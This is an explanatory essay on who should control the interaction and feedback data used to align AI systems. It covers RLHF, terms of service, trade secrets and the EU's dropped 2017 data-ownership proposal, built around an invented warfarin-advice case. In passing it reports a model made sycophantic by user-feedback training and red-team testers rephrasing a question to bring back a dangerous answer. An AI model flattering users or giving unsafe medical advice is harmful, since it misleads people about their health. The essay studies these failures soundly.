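# Who Should Control the Interaction and Feedback Data Used to Align AI Systems

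## What alignment data is and what controlling it means

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as the people who build them, use them and live with them want. A developer usually starts by training a large language model on a vast amount of text. The resulting model can continue a sentence but does not reliably answer a question. Developers rely on records of people interacting with the model to turn it into a usable assistant and to fix problems afterwards.

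Alignment data are the interaction and feedback records used to align AI systems, and they come in four kinds. Preference data are recorded human judgements of AI answers, such as ratings or choices between two answers. A conversation log stores the text of what a user typed or said and what the system replied, with metadata such as the time and the model version. A red-team record documents a deliberate attempt to make a system misbehave, and the result. Incident data record harm or near misses involving an AI system in real use.

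The companies that build and sell AI systems hold most alignment data. Users, paid raters, outside researchers, rival developers and regulators all have reasons to want some of it. These competing claims could be settled by making somebody the owner, or by leaving the data without an owner and giving several parties a right to use it. Lawyers and economists have argued over the same choice for other data, such as car sensor readings.

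### One exchange, four records

An invented case shows how complicated claims to this data can be. A driver who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks the car's voice assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take. The assistant runs on a language model that the carmaker licenses from an AI developer. It wrongly replies that the two drugs are fine together, when the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The driver half remembers a pharmacist's warning, doesn't take the ibuprofen, and taps the thumbs-down on the screen.

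The developer stores the conversation log, including the thumbs-down, on its servers. A contractor who labels data for the developer then compares two answers to the driver's question, the dangerous one and a new one that warns against ibuprofen and sends the driver to a pharmacist. The contractor's choice of the cautious answer is preference data. Next, the developer's testers rephrase the question in fifty ways to try to bring the dangerous answer back. They keep the successful attempts as a red-team record, which they use to test future models. Meanwhile, the driver has complained to the carmaker, whose safety staff file a near-miss report, which is incident data.

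### From one comparison to a changed system

The contractor's click influences the assistant through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual process, which starts with a model that can already hold a conversation. People compare its answers, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", and the developer commonly reduces each judgement to a winner and a loser.

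The developer then trains a reward model on these pairs. This is typically a copy of the language model with a small extra layer, so that it puts out a single number for an answer instead of more text. The number means nothing on its own. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons, turns the difference between two such scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

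Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers. Adding ten to both changes nothing, since only the gap counts.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the reward model at first scores the cautious answer 0.4 and the dangerous one 1.0, perhaps because the dangerous one is short and confident. The gap is −0.6, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.35 that a person would prefer the cautious answer. The contractor did prefer it, so the training loss, which measures how wrong the prediction was, is the negative logarithm of that probability, −ln(0.35), or about 1.04. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. If the scores end up at 1.7 for the cautious answer and 0.2 for the dangerous one, the gap is 1.5, the probability 0.82 and the loss 0.20.

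The size of the push on the gap is one minus the probability, so it falls from 0.65 to 0.18 as the reward model learns to predict the contractor's choice. Comparisons the model already gets right barely change it. At this step, at least, the model can learn more from a record of an unusual failure than from another routine record.

The assistant itself changes only at this stage. The developer has it write several answers to each of many prompts, and the reward model scores them. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a constraint that keeps it from drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut, skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the comparison pairs. A single comparison among many thousands rarely has a noticeable effect, but it still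 contributes to the parameters, and deleting it later doesn't change them.

Feedback from ordinary users can also be used in training. For an April 2025 update, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. It later judged that this change, combined with others, may have helped make the model sycophantic, or too ready to flatter and agree.

Paid raters are not fully reliable either. *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2025) re-examined part of Anthropic's set of comparisons and found plain mistakes, differences of taste, and pairs in which both answers were harmful. The original raters had no "both are bad" option, so they had to pick between two harmful answers more or less at random. If the contractor had faced two dangerous answers about warfarin, the formula would still have pushed one of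 them up. Anyone who obtains preference data from somebody else therefore also needs the rating instructions and the options raters could choose from, which are part of what makes the data useful.

### What the other three kinds add

Conversation logs add the range of real requests and people's reactions when an answer fails them. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, had language models read ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allowed it and look for points where the user's mood worsened. Conversations with such a point were roughly twice as likely to contain a breach of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one, the assistant had written spreadsheet code that deleted entire rows, and only the user's annoyed reply revealed the mistake. The driver's thumbs-down is a similar signal.

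Developers can also use logs to forecast how often a new model will misbehave in a given way after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's answer and has the new model write its own. Across about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though occasional errors were about ten times larger.

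Red-team records add failures that ordinary traffic is unlikely to contain. OpenAI says its replay method can detect failures only down to a rate of about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a random sample of a million has only about a one-in-ten chance of including it, so people have to search for such failures deliberately. In practice, red-team records are mixed with other kinds of data. Sheahan, for example, tested the automated readers on both real conversations and human red-teaming, with experts' labels for how serious each failure was.

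Incident data add a record of what happened outside the conversation. The driver's log ends with a thumbs-down. If there is a record of whether anybody swallowed the tablet, it is in the carmaker's file.

### Who contributed, and what there is to control

Four parties contributed to the warfarin records, and what each contributed has little to do with what each can access afterwards. The last column assumes a fairly ordinary arrangement between them.

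| Party | What it contributed | What it can reach afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | The question, a fact about the driver's health, the thumbs-down, the complaint | Perhaps a history in an app |
| Contractor | The judgement between two answers, and the time it took | The labelling tool, while the job lasts |
| AI developer | The model that wrote both answers, the servers, the rating instructions, the contractor's pay, the tests | The log, the comparison and the red-team record |
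| Carmaker | The car, its microphone and screen, the inquiry into the complaint | The incident file, and whatever part of the log its contract with the developer provides |

The Open Data Institute describes prompting a conversational AI tool as co-generation, meaning that several parties produce the data between them. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute's *ALI/ELI Principles for a Data Economy* (2023), a set of model rules for courts and legislators, ranks the contributions to such data. The person the information is about comes first, followed by whoever's activity or device produced the data, whoever assembled it into something of a new quality, and whoever made the software that generated it. On that ranking, the driver has the best claim to a say over the log and the developer's software counts least, although access to the log follows nearly the opposite order.

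The same principles give contributors a say but normally no share of the profits. Exceptions require that the contribution was irreplaceable or took significant effort or expense, that the profits are exceptionally high, and that the contributor was in no position to bargain. Someone who asked one question about ibuprofen would be very unlikely to qualify.

"Control" is too coarse a word for all this. The American Law Institute and European Law Institute use it for being able to access data and to decide why and how anyone processes it, while "access" means being able to read and use data, with or without control. A researcher who may query the logs on the developer's own server has access and no control. For alignment data it helps to go further and split control into six powers:

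- to collect, which means deciding whether a record comes into being and what goes into it (the developer and the carmaker settle this when they design the assistant);
- to use the record, for training, testing or research;
- to exclude others from it;
- to share it, by handing over a copy or by letting somebody work on it where it is;
- to delete it;
- to be paid for it.

Different people can hold these powers. The contractor was paid but has none of the other five. The driver might persuade the developer to delete the log but receive no payment for its use. A rule that settles one power can leave the others unchanged, so "the user owns the data" is an incomplete answer until someone specifies which powers ownership includes.

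### Exclusive rights, access rights and liability rules

An exclusive right in data is a right to forbid everyone else to use it, including people who never signed an agreement. This right is the core of property. Suppose a hospital wants to use the warfarin records to test medical chatbots. If someone holds an exclusive right in those records, the hospital needs their consent, and they can charge for it or refuse.

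An access right entitles the hospital to obtain or use data that someone else holds, on set conditions and without owning it. The conditions might be a fee, the removal of names, or a promise to use the data only for safety research. The hospital has this right against the data holder, the party that has the data on its systems and can grant or refuse access.

The liability rule lies between the two, letting the hospital use the data without consent but requiring it to pay. The term comes from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, a classic article on how the law protects the entitlements it grants. Under a property rule, anyone who wants the entitlement must buy it at a price the holder accepts. Under a liability rule, a state body sets the price, even if the holder would have asked for more. They add a third form, inalienability, which bars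 a sale even between a willing buyer and seller.

Different rules can apply to the same thing in different situations. Calabresi and Melamed give the example of a house, which a neighbour can buy only if the owner agrees but which the government can take if it pays compensation. A legislator could likewise let the developer shut competitors out of the driver's log, give a safety regulator access to it, and ban the sale of the health details.

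A liability rule only lifts a prohibition, which is a bigger limitation for data than for land. If the only copy of a record sits on a locked server, permission to use it doesn't help the hospital, whereas an access right obliges the data holder to make the record available. Like property rights, access rights have to be enforced. In Calabresi and Melamed's example, if a strong man grows communal cabbages and keeps a weaker neighbour away from them, the state has to step in just as it would to protect a private cabbage patch.

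### Many can use it, one can withhold it

Two economic properties of data explain why the choice between these rules is hard. The first is that data is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, contrast data with a kilogram of rice, which is gone once someone eats it. Any number of firms can train on the same million labelled images at the same time.

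Their simplest model puts a size on what sharing could add. Slightly relabelled, the data that a carmaker can draw on is

D = (a·x + (1 − a)·s·N) × Y

where Y is the data its own customers generate, x the fraction of that data it may use, N the number of equally large firms, s the fraction of the other firms' data it may use, and a the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Take ten firms, equal weights and full use of one's own data, again as an illustration. With no sharing, D is 0.5Y. With complete sharing it is 5.5Y, eleven times as much, and nobody has driven an extra mile.

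Alignment data fits this picture with some reservations, because copying it costs almost nothing but the benefit of an extra copy varies a good deal. Lambert explains that comparisons work best when the answers in them come from the model being trained or a close relative. A rival who copies the contractor's choice will therefore probably get less out of it than the developer did. A test loses its value as a test once developers have trained on it, and one might not want everybody to have a working attack.

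Data is also excludable, meaning that whoever stores it can keep others from using it. Jones and Tonetti observe that ideas leak when engineers change jobs, while a large body of data is easier to encrypt and monitor. In their model, firms that own data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to displace them, even when society would gain from wider use. Their remedy is to have consumers own the data instead. AI developers have another reason not to share their logs, which is that the conversations are private. OpenAI concedes that this gives developers better access to realistic test material than outside auditors have.

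A developer can exclude others from this data without owning it. The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) gives users of connected products access to the data those products generate. Its preamble describes manufacturers who decide through technical design what data exist and who can access them, "despite having no legal right to those data". The developer of the car's assistant is in much the same position, since it needs only control of the server and the password to keep a rival, a researcher or the driver from seeing the warfarin log.

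## How developers control the data now, through contracts, possession and secrecy

A developer can keep others from accessing the data on its servers, but it also wants permission to train on what users type. It gets that permission through the terms users accept when they sign up. Under most of these terms, users keep ownership but give the developer nearly all the rights that would make ownership useful.

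### What users own and what they license

Suppose the driver had asked about ibuprofen at home, using ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the driver keeps any rights in the question and owns the answer, because OpenAI transfers to users whatever rights it has in its models' output. OpenAI may still use both to provide, develop and improve its services, which includes training its models unless the driver opts out. Its *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same permission and opt-out.

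Smaller companies use similar terms. For *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) examined the contracts of 86 products, downloaded between January and May 2025. They started from a list of the fifty most visited generative AI websites and added products that a technology law firm's clients wanted to track. In 57 of the contracts, users own any copyright in the output. The provider claims ownership in four, and most of the rest don't address the user's rights.

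Of the 86 contracts, 73 give the provider a non-exclusive licence to the user's inputs, so the user can license the same material to others. None gives an exclusive licence. But the licences are broad. Only five of the 73 limit the provider to using the material to serve the person who submitted it. Another 35 let the provider use it to serve other customers too, 22 allow any business purpose, and ten set no limit. About half of the licences are irrevocable.

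These figures count products rather than users, so an obscure image generator gets the same weight as ChatGPT. They also concern copyright, which hardly matters for a question about a headache. As Newman and Sawicki point out, everyday prompts are too slight for copyright to protect, and the US Copyright Office holds that most AI output belongs to nobody. The driver therefore owns very little, and owning it doesn't include a right to see the developer's copy of the log, to decide who reads it, or to be paid when it improves the model.

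In 76 of the 86 contracts, only the provider may change the terms, and more than half of the 86 allow changes without meaningful notice. OpenAI promises at least 30 days' notice of changes that seriously disadvantage users. A user who objects has to stop using the service.

### Training by default

*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), is the best comparison of the large companies. They read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as these stood in May 2025, and coded them by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. They needed that many because the main privacy policies left out a good deal. OpenAI's practices alone were described across at least six documents.

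The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, though they studied policies and couldn't observe the training itself. Amazon's written policies didn't mention AI training, so they relied on a notice in its chat window. The way to opt out was easy to find at some companies but not at others. Meta offered no clear route. The paper is inconsistent about Google, listing an opt-out in a summary table but reporting no clear route in the text.

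Amazon, Meta and OpenAI could keep chats indefinitely. Google's default was 18 months, but if human reviewers had read a chat, Google detached it from the user's account and kept it for three years.

Until autumn 2025, Anthropic was the exception on training, since it used consumer chats only if the user had opted in. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) describes a pop-up that asked existing users whether to allow training. After October 8, they couldn't keep using Claude, its assistant, until they chose. Anthropic keeps new and resumed chats for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise. Deleted conversations aren't used in future training.

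Anthropic presents this as giving users a choice, and existing users did have to make one. But King and colleagues classify the new arrangement as opt-out, which fits the terms, since training goes ahead unless the user declines. The distinction matters because people rarely read terms of service. Newman and Sawicki cite research in which about one internet user in 500 clicked through to them. The Irish company's version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) binds anyone who uses the service, even if they have not expressly agreed.

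Some companies ask for still more. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the social network X, which offers the Grok assistant, now counts prompts and answers as user content. Users license X to use this content "for any purpose", including training, with access to the service as "sufficient compensation" under the terms.

### Where the opt-out stops

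Opting out of training doesn't necessarily exclude all of a user's data. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, reproduces a clause under which Anthropic still trains on material that the user submits feedback about and material flagged for safety review. Anthropic may use the flagged material to detect harmful content, enforce its policies or advance its safety research.

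These exceptions predate the 2025 change. Anthropic's earlier terms generally ruled out training on private chats but allowed the company to use feedback and to train its safety team's models on flagged chats. OpenAI also treats feedback separately. Its opt-out applies to "Content", defined as inputs and outputs, while another clause lets it use feedback "without restriction or compensation".

| Record | Anthropic | OpenAI |
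|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat, no opt-out | May train on it; keeps it five years | May train on it |
| Consumer chat after an opt-out | No training; keeps it 30 days | No training |
| Feedback | Trains on the material it concerns, even after an opt-out; keeps feedback five years | May use it without restriction or payment |
| Chat flagged for safety | Trains on it even after an opt-out | May use it to keep services safe; the terms set out no exception to the opt-out |
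| Business customers' traffic | Outside the consumer terms | No training unless the organisation opts in |

The exceptions to opt-outs, feedback and flagged chats, may matter more for alignment than routine conversations because unusual failures tend to turn up in them. A developer could lose a large share of its routine conversations to opt-outs and still keep many of the records it most needs.

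A reasonable defence of the feedback exception is that somebody who reports a bad answer presumably wants the company to fix it, and the driver probably would. But tapping an icon is weak evidence that the driver also agreed to let the company train on a conversation about a blood thinner, after telling it not to train on conversations.

### Business customers and paid raters

Companies that buy AI services get better terms than consumers do. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, and they describe the result as a two-tier system of privacy. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise did not apply to its commercial customers.

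The warfarin case falls on the business side of this line because the developer's customer is the carmaker, which in turn sells to the driver. Under ordinary business terms, the developer would have needed the carmaker's agreement to train on the driver's question. OpenAI's 2025 services agreement also makes the customer responsible for obtaining any consents needed from its own users. In practice, therefore, the carmaker decides whether the developer may train on the driver's log, and the driver may never see the contract that contains this decision.

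The contractor works under another contract, which may include two clauses common in freelance work. An assignment clause transfers to the developer any rights the contractor has in the work. Merely choosing answer B over answer A probably creates no copyright, so this clause transfers little unless the contractor also wrote explanations or new answers. A confidentiality clause has more effect because it bars the contractor from taking the comparisons to a rival or showing them to a journalist.

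Confidentiality protects users as well as the company. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers said they routinely saw identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from material shared with them. A clause forbidding such sharing would have protected that person, but a broadly worded one would also prevent a rater who keeps seeing dangerous medical answers from telling an outside researcher.

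### Can a developer ban rivals from training on its outputs?

OpenAI forbids users to develop competing models with its output, even if they own that output. Its *Business Terms* impose a similar ban on companies, with some exceptions. Its *Plugin Terms* also forbid outside app developers to build competing models from the requests their apps receive.

Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, found comparable bans at Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Midjourney, among others, but doubt that US courts would enforce many of them. Their argument begins with copyright, which normally lets an owner control copying by anyone. AI developers probably have no copyright in their models' outputs, because no human wrote them, and several developers give away any claim to them. The weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, may also lack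 copyright protection.

That leaves contracts, which bind only the people who agree to them. If a user posts a thousand ChatGPT answers online and a rival collects them, the user's contract with OpenAI does not bind the rival.

Even a rival that did accept the terms has two possible defences. One is preemption, the rule that federal copyright law overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. The website Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions of song lyrics. Genius didn't own the copyright in the lyrics, so it sued for breach of its terms of service, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law blocked the claim. Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 decision in which the court reasoned that contract rights differ from copyright because they bind only the parties to the contract. Whether the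 defence succeeds therefore depends partly on which court hears the case.

The rival's other defence is competition law. A company can usually refuse to serve a competitor, but courts are more suspicious when it offers a service on condition that the customer not compete.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, developers had enforced these terms only by suspending accounts. None had sued for damages or an injunction, though they had had many reasons to. Early in 2025, for example, similarities between the outputs of OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese developer DeepSeek's R1 led to accusations of "IP theft". The absence of lawsuits could mean that developers expect to lose, or just that suing is expensive and suspending accounts is quick.

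If the argument is right, outputs that have already left the developer's server are free to use, but nobody gains access to the logs and labels that remain there. A rival that questions the repaired assistant will get the cautious answer about ibuprofen, and so benefits indirectly from the contractor's judgement. But it won't see the comparison itself, the driver's thumbs-down, or which of the fifty rephrasings brought the dangerous answer back. The developer can withhold those records because it holds the only copies, even if every ban on competing models turns out to be void.

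### Who keeps what the model has learned

Contracts also settle who benefits from changes to the model. McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, argues that AI companies use them to create something close to property in what their systems learn from customers. McCabe spent twenty years negotiating technology contracts, and the argument is about how several ordinary clauses work together:

- The contract describes the AI as a service, so using it gives the customer no stake in the system.
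- It defines the customer's output as the text or image that comes back, which leaves out any change to the model's weights.
- It reserves to the company all rights it doesn't expressly grant, and treats improvements as part of the company's service, whoever's data produced them.
- It bans reverse engineering and the training of competitors, so the customer can't recover the learning from outside.

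McCabe gives the example of a bank that licenses a fraud detection system. The bank's transactions, fraud labels and corrections make the system much more accurate. Under the contract, the vendor owns these improvements, and it later sells the better system to the bank's competitors. The bank can switch suppliers, but the vendor keeps what the system learned from the bank's data, and the new supplier has to start again.

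A bank has lawyers and agreed to the deal, presumably in return for a better or cheaper service, which is a reason to uphold it. McCabe accepts that contracts should normally stand but questions how much the bank could have understood, because it can't inspect the weights or measure its own contribution to them, and the value appears only after it has signed. McCabe adds that even large customers, who bargain over price and liability, almost never negotiate this point. That claim rests largely on professional experience, and a survey of signed agreements would help test it.

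McCabe wants courts to examine such a clause more closely when it gives the company exclusive control over something that intellectual property law leaves unowned, the customer couldn't see or value what it was giving up, and enforcement would undermine copyright's deliberate refusal to protect systems and methods. Courts could then read the clause narrowly or decline to enforce parts of it.

"Close to property" seems a fair description, except that these clauses, unlike an exclusive right, don't hold against strangers to the contract. McCabe's concern is also weaker where a business customer's data isn't used for training, which is the default with the big general-purpose assistants. It applies more clearly to consumers, who have no lawyers and whose chats are used for training. If the driver's complaint helps make an assistant safer, the developer can sell that improvement to every carmaker,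 but the driver can't take it to another assistant.

### When logs and labels are trade secrets

Trade secret law strengthens the control that developers get from possession and contracts. Under the US test, which McCabe summarises, information qualifies if its secrecy gives it independent economic value and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The information doesn't have to be registered or creative. Passwords, restricted access and confidentiality clauses help show that the holder took such steps.

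A large set of preference comparisons could meet this test fairly easily, because competitors would save money by having it and only the developer and its contractors have seen it. A single click has little value on its own and probably wouldn't qualify.

A developer could hardly claim a single exchange as a secret against the user who took part in it, because the user knows the question and the answer and ordinarily has no duty to keep them confidential. A collection of a million logs is different, because each user knows only a tiny part of it and nobody outside the company knows the whole, including the patterns of failure that show up only across many conversations.

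Much of a red-team record's value may come from secrecy, because competitors can more easily test against a widely known attack and attackers can more easily use it. A carmaker's incident data can qualify as a trade secret while it stays in the company's internal files, but it loses protection to the extent that the facts become public.

Trade secret protection is weaker than an exclusive right. It covers theft and breach of confidence, but others may discover the same information independently or by reverse engineering a product they obtained lawfully. Trade secret law doesn't stop an outside tester from using the developer's warfarin attack if they discovered it independently. But contracts can ban reverse engineering, and some also restrict outside safety testing. Henderson and Lemley report that US courts disagree about whether to enforce bans on reverse engineering.

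Secrecy is a good reason not to publish a record, but a weaker reason to withhold it from a researcher who will sign a confidentiality agreement, because a secret disclosed in confidence normally remains secret. The law can also require data holders to share some secrets, as the EU's Data Act does, with exceptions that let them refuse.

### Do the developers' reasons justify this much control?

Developers give safety as a reason for collecting and keeping chats. Anthropic told users that their data would help it detect harmful content and avoid flagging harmless conversations. This is plausible, since OpenAI's researchers have found failures by studying user reactions in logs. But Anthropic also listed better coding and reasoning among the benefits, so safety wasn't the only purpose. Neither company treats the safety need as overriding, because both leave business traffic out of training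 by default, even though the driver's dangerous answer came through a business product.

The safety argument supports use by the developer, but it is only a weak reason to exclude everyone else. If logs reveal dangerous medical advice, a regulator or a hospital could learn from them too. Excluding others makes more sense when the logs contain working attacks, because wider access could itself cause harm.

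Privacy is a much better reason to keep outsiders away from raw conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their work, and removing a name doesn't always hide who is speaking. But the same reasoning applies to the developer. Among the six companies that King and colleagues studied, only Microsoft described removing identifying details from chats before training, although Anthropic has since said that it uses automated tools to filter or obscure sensitive data. Privacy can justify strict conditions on anyone who reads the warfarin log, including the developer's own staff, but it isn't a reason to stop a user who is happy to share a conversation from letting a competitor train on the answers.

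The commercial argument for developer control is that it protects investment. Developers pay for computing power, researchers and raters, and a rival can copy some of the result cheaply. Henderson and Lemley describe how researchers at Stanford built a small model called Alpaca partly by questioning OpenAI's system and training on the replies. If such copying became easy enough, a company might spend less on improving its system's answers. Henderson and Lemley are unsympathetic to the bans on competition, and note that the developers trained their own models on material they had scraped from others.

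Uncertainty about legal rights hasn't deterred investment so far. McCabe cites $252 billion in corporate investment in AI in 2024, when no statute gave companies ownership of what their models learned and no court had enforced a ban on competing models. This suggests that developers didn't need a new property right to invest. But they had closed servers and secrecy throughout, so it doesn't prove that investment would survive without any protection. The investment argument is also stronger for some records than for others. The developer paid for the contractor's comparison and might not have commissioned it if competitors could have had it at once. The developer would have had the driver's question anyway, because it came through a service the carmaker was already paying for.

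## The exclusive right in data that the European Commission proposed in 2017 and dropped

Contracts and secrecy don't protect a developer against a third party who obtains its data lawfully. An exclusive right would, because it binds people who never signed an agreement. The European Commission, which drafts the EU's laws, suggested such a right for machine-generated data in January 2017 and had dropped the idea by April 2018.

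The legal scholar Hugenholtz, in *Data Property* (2017), links the proposal to apparent demands from the car industry and to Günther Oettinger, who led the Commission's digital department until 2016. In a newspaper article in October 2016, Oettinger called data the "gold of the future" and asked whether the readings from a car's sensors belonged to the carmaker, the car's owner, the company that made the sensors, or nobody. Hugenholtz also detects a fear that large American companies would take valuable European data. German business was divided, though, and the country's main industry federation did not support a property right in data.

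### What the Commission put forward

The European Commission presented the right as one of six options in a policy paper, *Building a European Data Economy*. The others were guidance on contracts, technical tools for exchanging data, default contract rules, access for public authorities and scientists, and paid access for other companies. The Commission complained that companies mostly kept their machines' data to themselves. A manufacturer could become the "de facto" owner of what a machine recorded, even after selling the machine, and could stop the customer from letting anyone else use the data.

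The Commission reasoned that an exclusive right could increase data sharing if the customer held it. The right would go to the "data producer", meaning the owner or long-term user of the device, such as someone who leases it. A farmer could then license a tractor's readings to a software company without asking the tractor's maker for permission.

The right would have covered data that sensors or computer processes create without direct human intervention. It excluded personal data, so data that identified a living person would have been covered only after being anonymised.

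A longer staff paper set out the legal details of the right, which Zech examines in *Building a European Data Economy* (2017), an article with the same title as the Commission's paper. The producer could use the data, license it, and sue anyone who used it without permission. But the right would cover only the data as code, not the information in it. If a car logged an outside temperature of minus three degrees, other companies would need a licence to copy or analyse the log file, but anyone could still report the temperature or measure it themselves.

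Under the proposed exceptions, the manufacturer would keep non-exclusive access to the data, and so would public authorities for purposes such as traffic management. The staff paper added publicly funded scientists, as well as private companies that need certain data for a public purpose, such as balancing an electricity grid. Zech accepts that a manufacturer should have free use of the data to monitor its products for safety, but not to improve them in general, because its competitors would have to pay for the same opportunity. That line would be hard to draw for an AI system, because retraining the car's assistant on the warfarin exchange makes it both safer and a better product.

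The staff paper also sketched a weaker version, which Kerber, in *Rights on Data* (2017), likens to the protection of trade secrets. It would protect whoever lawfully held the data against people who obtained it improperly. The holder could claim damages and ask a court to stop further use of the data and keep products built on it off the market. If the contractor secretly passed the warfarin comparisons to a rival, the developer could try to block the rival's next model. Nobody would gain ownership of the data, but the main beneficiaries would be the manufacturers and developers who already have it. The Commission's staff warned that on its own this version could entrench a market that was already failing.

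### The consultation and the retreat

The Commission asked for comments between January and April 2017. According to its *Summary report of the public consultation on Building a European Data Economy* (2017), 380 people and organisations filled in the questionnaire, though few answered every question. Two thirds of those who answered wanted the Commission to encourage wider data sharing, and 47% reported difficulty getting data from other businesses. Even so, most opposed ownership-type rights, and most also opposed obligations to license data. Support for compulsory licensing was stronger for data from cars and smart farming, where a significant number of respondents called for it.

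Businesses and organisations sent 332 of the 380 responses, so the results don't represent public opinion. Many of these respondents presumably held data that the new right would have assigned to their customers. A majority also wanted businesses to keep deciding who gets access to their data. The result is good evidence that industry wasn't asking for a new property right, but it is little evidence of whether one would have worked. Respondents disliked access rights as well, so the result doesn't favour those either.

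The Commission dropped the proposal. Its *Towards a common European data space* (2018) reported that stakeholders didn't favour a "data ownership" right and that the crucial question was "not so much about ownership, but about how access is organised". It instead set out principles for companies to follow in their contracts. For example, contracts should state clearly who will receive a product's data and for what purpose, and recognise that several parties helped create the data. The EU later legislated for access rights in the Data Act of 2023.

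### The case for a property right

The arguments for the proposal may be sound even though the Commission dropped it. Zech, in *A Legal Framework for a Data Economy* (2016), argued that rights to use data could create a functioning market. At present, a company that buys data relies on a chain of contracts. If a copy leaks, competitors may use the same data for free, and the buyer may not know whether anyone can stop them. A right defined by law would give buyers and sellers something standard to trade, as a land title does, so they would have less to negotiate each time.

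Hugenholtz, who opposes the right, concedes part of this. Economists at the Commission's own research centre thought legal uncertainty about ownership might make data markets less efficient, but found no compelling reason to intervene.

Zech also thinks that whoever bears the risk of running a machine should own its data. The law sometimes makes the person who runs a machine pay for any harm it causes, even if they did nothing wrong. Giving that person the value of the machine's data would mean that whoever bears the costs also gets the benefits. Naming an owner in law would also give courts a starting point for judging contracts. They could refuse to enforce standard terms under which customers sign the right away for little in return.

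Another argument for property comes from a puzzle that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer can't tell what information is worth without seeing it, but once they have seen it they have no reason to pay. Say a hospital is thinking of buying ten thousand comparisons of medical answers. The seller is afraid to show them, and the hospital won't pay for something it hasn't checked. With an exclusive right, the seller could show the hospital the whole file, because the hospital would still need a licence to use it.

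For large data sets, there are simpler ways around the paradox. The seller can show a hundred comparisons, or one per cent of the file, let the hospital run its own checks on the seller's server, or ask it to sign a confidentiality agreement. The paradox is more serious for a red-team record, because a single example may reveal how the whole attack works. But the Commission's right would have helped little there. It covered the code but not the idea, so a buyer who understood the attack could have written a new version.

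### Who would own the warfarin records?

The right would have covered little of the alignment data in the warfarin case, because people created most of it and much of it is personal.

| Part of the records | Did a machine create it without direct human intervention? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's question and thumbs-down | No | Outside the right |
| Assistant's answer | Arguably, since software wrote it, though in reply to a person | Perhaps covered, once anonymised |
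| Time, model version and car sensor readings | Yes | Covered, once anonymised |
| Contractor's choice between two answers | No | Outside the right |
| Testers' fifty rephrasings | No, unless a program wrote them | Mostly outside the right |
| Carmaker's near-miss report | No | Outside, apart from any automatic readings attached to it |

It is unclear who would own the assistant's answer. The Commission would have given the right to the owner or long-term user of "the device". If the device is the car, the right would go to the driver, or perhaps to an employer who provides the car. But the language model runs on a server, so the device might be the server instead. The right would then go to the AI developer, or to the cloud company that rents the server to the developer.

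The Commission's questionnaire used a slightly different test, based on who operates the equipment at their own economic risk. That doesn't settle the matter, since the driver bears the financial risk of the car and the developer bears the financial risk of the model. Zech admits that the idea of a single producer is difficult to apply when machines belonging to different people work as a network. It works well enough for one machine with one operator, which might describe a factory robot but not a chatbot in a car.

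Investment doesn't clearly settle who should hold the right either. The driver paid for the car, but Kerber points out that a manufacturer may sell a device more cheaply because it expects to use the data. The lower price is then the manufacturer's investment in the data. Under the staff paper, parties who invested jointly could hold the right jointly, unless they agreed otherwise. The driver, the carmaker, the developer and the cloud company could therefore all own the same sentence about ibuprofen.

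### When each owner can say no

Joint ownership can make data harder to use. Suppose each of the four owners independently agrees to a proposed use for 95% of records. All four will agree for about 81% of the records (0.95⁴), so nearly a fifth of the data is unusable even though every owner is cooperative. With ten owners, about 60% would be usable.

Economists call this kind of situation an anticommons, in which so many people can keep others out of a resource that it goes to waste. The better-known tragedy of the commons is the opposite problem, where people overuse a resource because nobody can keep others out.

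The four owners probably wouldn't decide independently. If they objected to the same records, the loss would be closer to 5% than to 19%. For alignment, though, which records are lost matters more than the average loss, because unusual failures matter most. A carmaker that consents 95% of the time could be refusing exactly the 5% of records in which its assistant gave dangerous advice, leaving a safety researcher with a large data set that lacks the most useful records.

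Defenders of property can reply, following another economist, Ronald Coase, that if bargaining costs little, it matters less who owns something at first, because it will tend to end up with whoever values it most. For a single exchange about ibuprofen, however, the cost of finding and persuading four owners could easily exceed the value of the record. Zech suggests a compulsory licence for certain kinds of analysis, under which an owner would be paid but could not block the use. That would solve much of the problem, but it would also turn the exclusive right into something closer to a liability rule.

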